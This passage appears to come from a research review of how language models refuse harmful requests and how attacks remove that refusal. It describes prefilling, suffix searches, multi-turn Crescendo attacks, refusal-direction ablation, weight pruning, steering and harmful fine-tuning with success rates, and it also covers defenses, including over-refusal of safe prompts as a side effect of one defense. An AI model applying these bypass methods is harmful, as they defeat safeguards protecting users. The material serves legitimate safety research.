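The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt that asks the model to consider safety. All figures are percentages. The multi-turn attack is Crescendo, which leads the model toward a harmful answer over several messages.

| Setting | Unsafe prompts refused | Multi-turn attack success | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 58.3 | 55.9 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
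| Safety system prompt | 69.5 | 29.4 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0 | 32.6 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

At the higher value, the model refuses nearly all unsafe prompts, but it refuses two thirds of safe ones and loses about half of its accuracy on both benchmarks. The system prompt stops more of the multi-turn attacks with much smaller side effects.

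The formula helps explain the excess refusals. On a harmless prompt the feature's activation is normally zero, so clamping adds the whole vector $c\,d_j$, much as activation addition adds the refusal direction. Refusals don't explain all of the lost accuracy, because O'Brien and colleagues saw none on the benchmark questions. The feature's direction must also interfere with other computations.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* gets better results by changing many features slightly. Its method, CC-Delta, compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak template, looking only at the words the two prompts share. It selects the features that the template consistently strengthens or weakens and reverses the change:

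$$x' = x + \alpha \sum_{j \in S} \Delta_j d_j,$$

where $S$ is the set of selected features, $\Delta_j$ the average change to reverse and $\alpha$ the strength of the defense. The sum is the same for every prompt, so a provider can compute it once and doesn't need to run the SAE afterwards.

Across four models, CC-Delta gave more safety for a given loss of performance than steering with an ordinary difference in means. It learned from five jailbreak templates but also helped against rewritten requests and PAIR attacks that adapted to the defended model. The tests did not include gradient-guided suffix searches.

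The main drawback was that the models became worse at following instructions. Effective protection often took tens or hundreds of features, which may be why O'Brien and colleagues got poor results using just one.

Just passing activations through an SAE can also disrupt suffix attacks. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activation $x$ at one middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, discarding whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Across six models of 2 to 70 billion parameters, GCG's median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05%, even though the attacker ran the search on the modified model and computed gradients through the SAE. For a search that doesn't use gradients, the success rate fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

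Suffixes found on unmodified models transferred less well when the SAE used fewer features at a time. On Gemma-2 9B, they worked 21.2% of the time with about 310 active features and 0.9% of the time with 11. But using fewer features also discards more of the activation, so part of the protection may come from making the model less capable. Saiyed and colleagues found that middle layers offered the best compromise between protection and ordinary performance. Both searches optimized the model's output without trying to control which features the SAE kept.

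## What the attacks show about shallow safety training

Researchers often conclude from these attacks that safety training is shallow, but they mean different things by it. Some mean that the first few tokens of a reply decide whether the model refuses. Others mean that refusal occupies only a few activation dimensions or weights. "Shallow" can also mean that an attacker can remove refusal without harming the model's other abilities, or that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in place.

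A model's safety training can be shallow in one sense but not in another. For example, a model might be able to refuse at any point in a reply but still depend on a single direction to do so. The ablation results most directly measure damage to other abilities, which is often small on standard benchmarks and larger on harder tests. The other three senses of shallowness need separate evidence.

### The first few tokens

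Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then wrote the opening words of base models' replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

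| Opening supplied | Llama-2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfill it. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words more likely. If $h$ is a harmful reply to request $x$ and $h_1$ is its first token, then

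$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.8. The probability of the harmful reply falls from 40% to 0.08%, but an attacker who supplies the first token raises it to 80%.

To see whether real models follow this pattern, Qi and colleagues gave the chat and base versions of a model the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at each token $k$:

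$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right).$$

For both Llama and Gemma, the gap was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Supplying five tokens of a harmful answer made Llama-2-7B-Chat continue harmfully 42.1% of the time, and 40 tokens raised this to 57.0%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also changed the early tokens most. The share of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps and to 87.9% after six.

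Qi and colleagues also trained the model to recover after starting a harmful answer, using 256 safety examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. After this training, prefilling succeeded at most 4.5% of the time, and GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Weak control over later tokens therefore seems to be one reason suffixes work. The retrained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

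Recent models still have this weakness. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that every model it tested was vulnerable, and that attacks on most of them almost always succeeded when the attacker could try every prefilling strategy in the study.

The weakness is more in what the model writes than in its ability to detect harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open the assistant's turn, inserted them partway through a reply, and read the activations there. Harmful replies were easier to identify from the activations when the markers came later in the reply.

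### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights that refusal depends on in two Llama-2 chat models. They scored each weight by

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if the weight were zero. They computed the scores once on refusals and once on ordinary replies, then selected the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary replies.

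Removing less than 3% of the 7B model's weights raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%, while average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. The loss in accuracy may be larger than it sounds, because guessing would score around 37.5%, given that three of the tests offer two choices and three offer about four. A fall from 58% to 50% would remove about two fifths of the model's margin over guessing.

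A second method gave a cleaner result. For each weight matrix $W$, Wei and colleagues found the output directions that matter most for refusals and removed only the part at right angles to those that matter for ordinary replies:

$$W' = W - (I - \Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\,W,$$

where $\Pi^s$ projects onto the directions important for refusals and $\Pi^u$ onto those important for ordinary replies. This resembles weight orthogonalization, except that every matrix has its own directions. Removing six of them out of 4,096 stopped refusals on 71% of harmful requests, and on 97% when the attacker also used an adversarial suffix. Accuracy stayed at 58%.

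Both results rely on phrase matching, so they show that refusals disappeared, not that the answers were harmful. They also don't show that refusal exists only in those weights. When Wei and colleagues froze about two thirds of the weights, chosen for their importance to refusal, and fine-tuned the rest on 50 everyday instructions, the attack success rate still reached 85%, compared with 91% without freezing. Evidently, fine-tuning could still remove refusals by changing only the remaining weights.

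*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compares the main directions in which different kinds of training change a model's weights, and finds that those for helpful and harmful training overlap strongly, with no separate subspace for safety. Both findings can be true if safety training changes weights that also serve many other purposes, but refusal depends on a few of them that an attacker can remove.

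### From the attacks to shallowness

The argument that the attacks expose shallow training runs roughly as follows:

1. A small change to the activations, the weights or the prompt stops a model from refusing.
2. The model then gives harmful answers and keeps its other abilities.
3. If training had instilled refusal thoroughly, so small a change could not remove it.
4. Safety training is therefore shallow.

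There is good evidence that small changes stop refusals in open models that lack special defenses. Anyone who can edit a model's weights can also fine-tune them, though, and Qi and colleagues stopped refusals that way in six training steps. Directional ablation therefore adds little evidence that refusal can be removed, but it does show what refusal depends on.

The claim that models give harmful answers once they stop refusing is well supported for weight edits but much less so for prompts, where phrase matching sometimes counted many attacks as successes that the HarmBench classifier rejected. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) who tests models for dangerous capabilities reported, without giving figures, that jailbreak prompts usually get weaker answers to extreme requests than fine-tuning does.

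Harmful knowledge survives safety training, and this is visible even without an attack. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* found that models refuse a hazardous question when it is open-ended but answer the same question as multiple choice. The probability of a refusal builds gradually through the layers in the open-ended version, but in the multiple-choice version the model selects a letter partway through and the refusal never forms. Disabling the attention heads that select the letter partly restored refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. However, picking the right letter takes less knowledge than writing out a working procedure.

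The third premise, that a behavior is easy to remove only if it was trained superficially, is the weak one. A behavior may be easy to remove because the model represents it cleanly, even if the training was thorough. Language models also have directions for sentiment and for the language of a text, and researchers don't conclude from this that the models learned those things superficially.

Ablation also can't measure how strong the refusal signal is. Suppose two models refuse when the component along the refusal direction exceeds 5. On harmful prompts, the component averages 6 in a lightly trained model and 60 in a heavily trained one. Ablation sets both to zero, so neither model refuses. A suffix that lowers the component by 10 would jailbreak the first model but not the second. Resistance to adversarial prompts is therefore better evidence of how strong the training was than resistance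 to ablation.

Labunets compared successive published versions of OLMo-2 1B, from the base model through each stage of chat training. Every chat-trained version refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, but ablating the refusal direction removed substantially fewer refusals after the first stage than after the later ones. In this model, refusals were easier to remove after further training, which is the reverse of what the third premise predicts. The comparison doesn't show what caused the change, because the stages differ in data and method as well as in the amount of training.

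The attacks therefore support a narrower conclusion: current safety training leaves refusal easy to remove for anyone who has the weights.

### Refusal before safety training

Refusal may not originate in safety training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. Measured by phrase matching, refusal rates averaged 48% for the base models and 90% for the chat models. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests. Chat training as a whole therefore raised refusal of harmful requests by 42 percentage points without making the models more likely to refuse harmless ones.

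In two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the base version already used the refusal direction. Ablating it removed nearly all of the base model's refusals, and adding the chat model's direction made the base model refuse more often. This is further evidence against the third premise, because refusals learned before chat training were just as easy to remove.

Developers trained Qwen and Gemma after ChatGPT's release, so the base models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT refusals in their training text. Commenters also pointed out that Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text out of its training data, and that the next version of Qwen was trained partly on text generated by earlier Qwen models.

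LLaMA 1 7B, which predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt. Steering it with its own refusal direction often produced replies that it didn't understand or couldn't help, and ablating the direction did not stop its refusals. One commenter found that Pythia 12B, another older model, refused 13% of requests. OLMo-2's base version hardly refused at all in Labunets's tests. The share of refusal behavior that safety training creates therefore varies between models, and probably depends on the base model's training data.

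Training seems to change how models use information they already represent. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) found that the neurons controlling refusal in chat models already distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the base versions. There they respond to the harmful words themselves, but after chat training they respond at the template tokens just before the reply, where they can affect whether the model refuses.

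Other evidence suggests that safety training changes more than refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed the weights that models use to write harmful answers. The weights for different kinds of harm overlapped far more with each other than with those for trivia questions. The paper concludes that safety training first adds a refusal mechanism, and that later training compresses the ability to write harmful answers into a small set of weights. If so, safety training also changes how models produce harmful answers, though they still have the knowledge to do so.

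### Reasoning models

When a model reasons before it answers, its output begins with the reasoning, and any refusal comes later. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict from an activation whether a model would refuse, then applied it at every token of the reasoning. In poorly defended models, the predicted probability of refusal rose, leveled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. Well-defended models such as Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no drop.

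Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress refusal. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. They also fine-tuned models on the 700 safety examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. For DeepSeek's 8B distilled model, this cut the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0%, while training on the full set cut it to 2.5%.

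They describe the level stretch as an intention to refuse, but it may only be recognition of harm. The probe was trained on AdvBench requests that were refused and everyday conversations that were answered, which differ in topic as well as in outcome. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, and the probe could have picked up either. If it picked up harmfulness, the models represent the request as harmful throughout but never form an intention to refuse. The effect of disabling the heads is stronger evidence than the probe that something suppresses refusal at the end.

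In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the activations from the effect of the written reasoning. They steered the same DeepSeek model against its refusal direction on 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. The table shows how often it then complied.

| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39 |
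| Yes | Removed | 70 |
| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94 |
| No | Written earlier under steering | 48 |

The original reasoning contained arguments for refusal and partly counteracted the steering. When the reasoning was instead written under steering, the model complied with 48% of requests even after the steering stopped. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also found that the chain of thought causally affects whether a model refuses.

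Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more robust to changes in their activations. This holds only if the attacker keeps the model's original reasoning, which a real attacker has no reason to do. An attacker who steers the model and lets it generate new reasoning succeeds 94% of the time, about as often as steering succeeds on ordinary chat models.

The results come from one model, and its reported baselines differ. Yang and colleagues report that the model refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests without steering, while Yin and colleagues measured a 32% success rate on the same benchmark. Their use of different Llama Guard versions may explain part of the gap. Phrase matching would have been less accurate than Llama Guard, since it recognized only 36% of this model's refusals in a hand-labeled sample.

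### What attacks on refusal leave out

Almost all of these experiments measure whether a model declines a request, not whether it tells the truth, avoids manipulating people, or pursues its developer's goals when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Removing refusal can change some of a model's other attitudes, as the stock-picking experiment suggested, but that doesn't show that the rest of its training disappears too. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that finding localized components for refusal shows that some refusal is modular, but not that safety as a whole is an added filter.

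How easily someone can ablate a model's refusal direction also reveals little about how well a closed system resists attack. A provider that keeps its weights private can check requests and replies with separate classifiers, or read the model's activations as it runs. An attacker then has to get past the classifiers as well as the model's refusals. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, expect such filters to stop many attacks but not all of them.

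### Keeping the knowledge out

If safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in place, developers could try to stop the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter discarded any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents. A less strict version, applied to the final phase of training, used a small classifier to select which of such documents to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

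The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on dual-use biology. A model could have scored 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the filters did not appear to weaken unrelated abilities.

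The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning better than models protected after training, even when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. Circuit breakers failed quickly even under fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia. By comparison, six steps undid refusal in Llama 2. But the two tests measure different things, because a filtered model has to learn knowledge that a refusing model already has.

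Ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which a determined attacker could afford. O'Brien and colleagues think the training material would be harder to get. The public biology dataset and its tests belong to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to produce.

Models trained on filtered data still used the answer when a passage in the prompt contained it. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with such a passage. A model that can search the web may therefore recover much of the information that filtering removed.

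Filtering training data also works better for removing dangerous facts than for reducing a model's willingness to produce harmful text. Two other groups removed toxic and generally harmful text, and found that their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a pathogen, and that these come from a small share of its training text. They contrast this with writing abuse, which takes no special knowledge. Filtering can therefore replace refusal only for some dangers. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained had no chat training, so their experiment doesn't test how filtering and refusal work together.

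### A basic weakness or a replaceable method

Some researchers trace the problem to how language models learn. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that training on one token at a time inherently gives early tokens a strong signal and later tokens a weak one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this under stated assumptions. Once a harmful reply is under way, the gradients at later tokens are small, so each update leaves the model's predictions there close to the base model's, and the gradients are small again at the next update. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that capabilities, too, are extremely hard to remove once a base model has them.

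Other training methods have produced different results. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained a model on safety examples in stages, which made its total suppression of harmful tokens about three times as large as with standard preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100 of the reply, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which cut the attack success rate on the base model from 9.89% to between 1.01% and 2.92%. Training with parts of the refusal direction missing also made ablation fail on some models.

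The evidence on token depth favors the second view. Qi and colleagues largely fixed the prefilling weakness with a few hundred examples, and even the theorem suggests that making harmful continuations less predictable late in the reply would help, because the gradients there would grow. Dependence on a single direction also seems to result from particular training choices, including starting every refusal with the same words.

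The case for a basic weakness is much stronger when the attacker can fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Better refusal training has not stopped that attack and has no obvious way to, because the attacker can keep training after the developer stops. Of the approaches here, only data filtering forces the attacker to teach the model the missing knowledge as well as remove its refusals.
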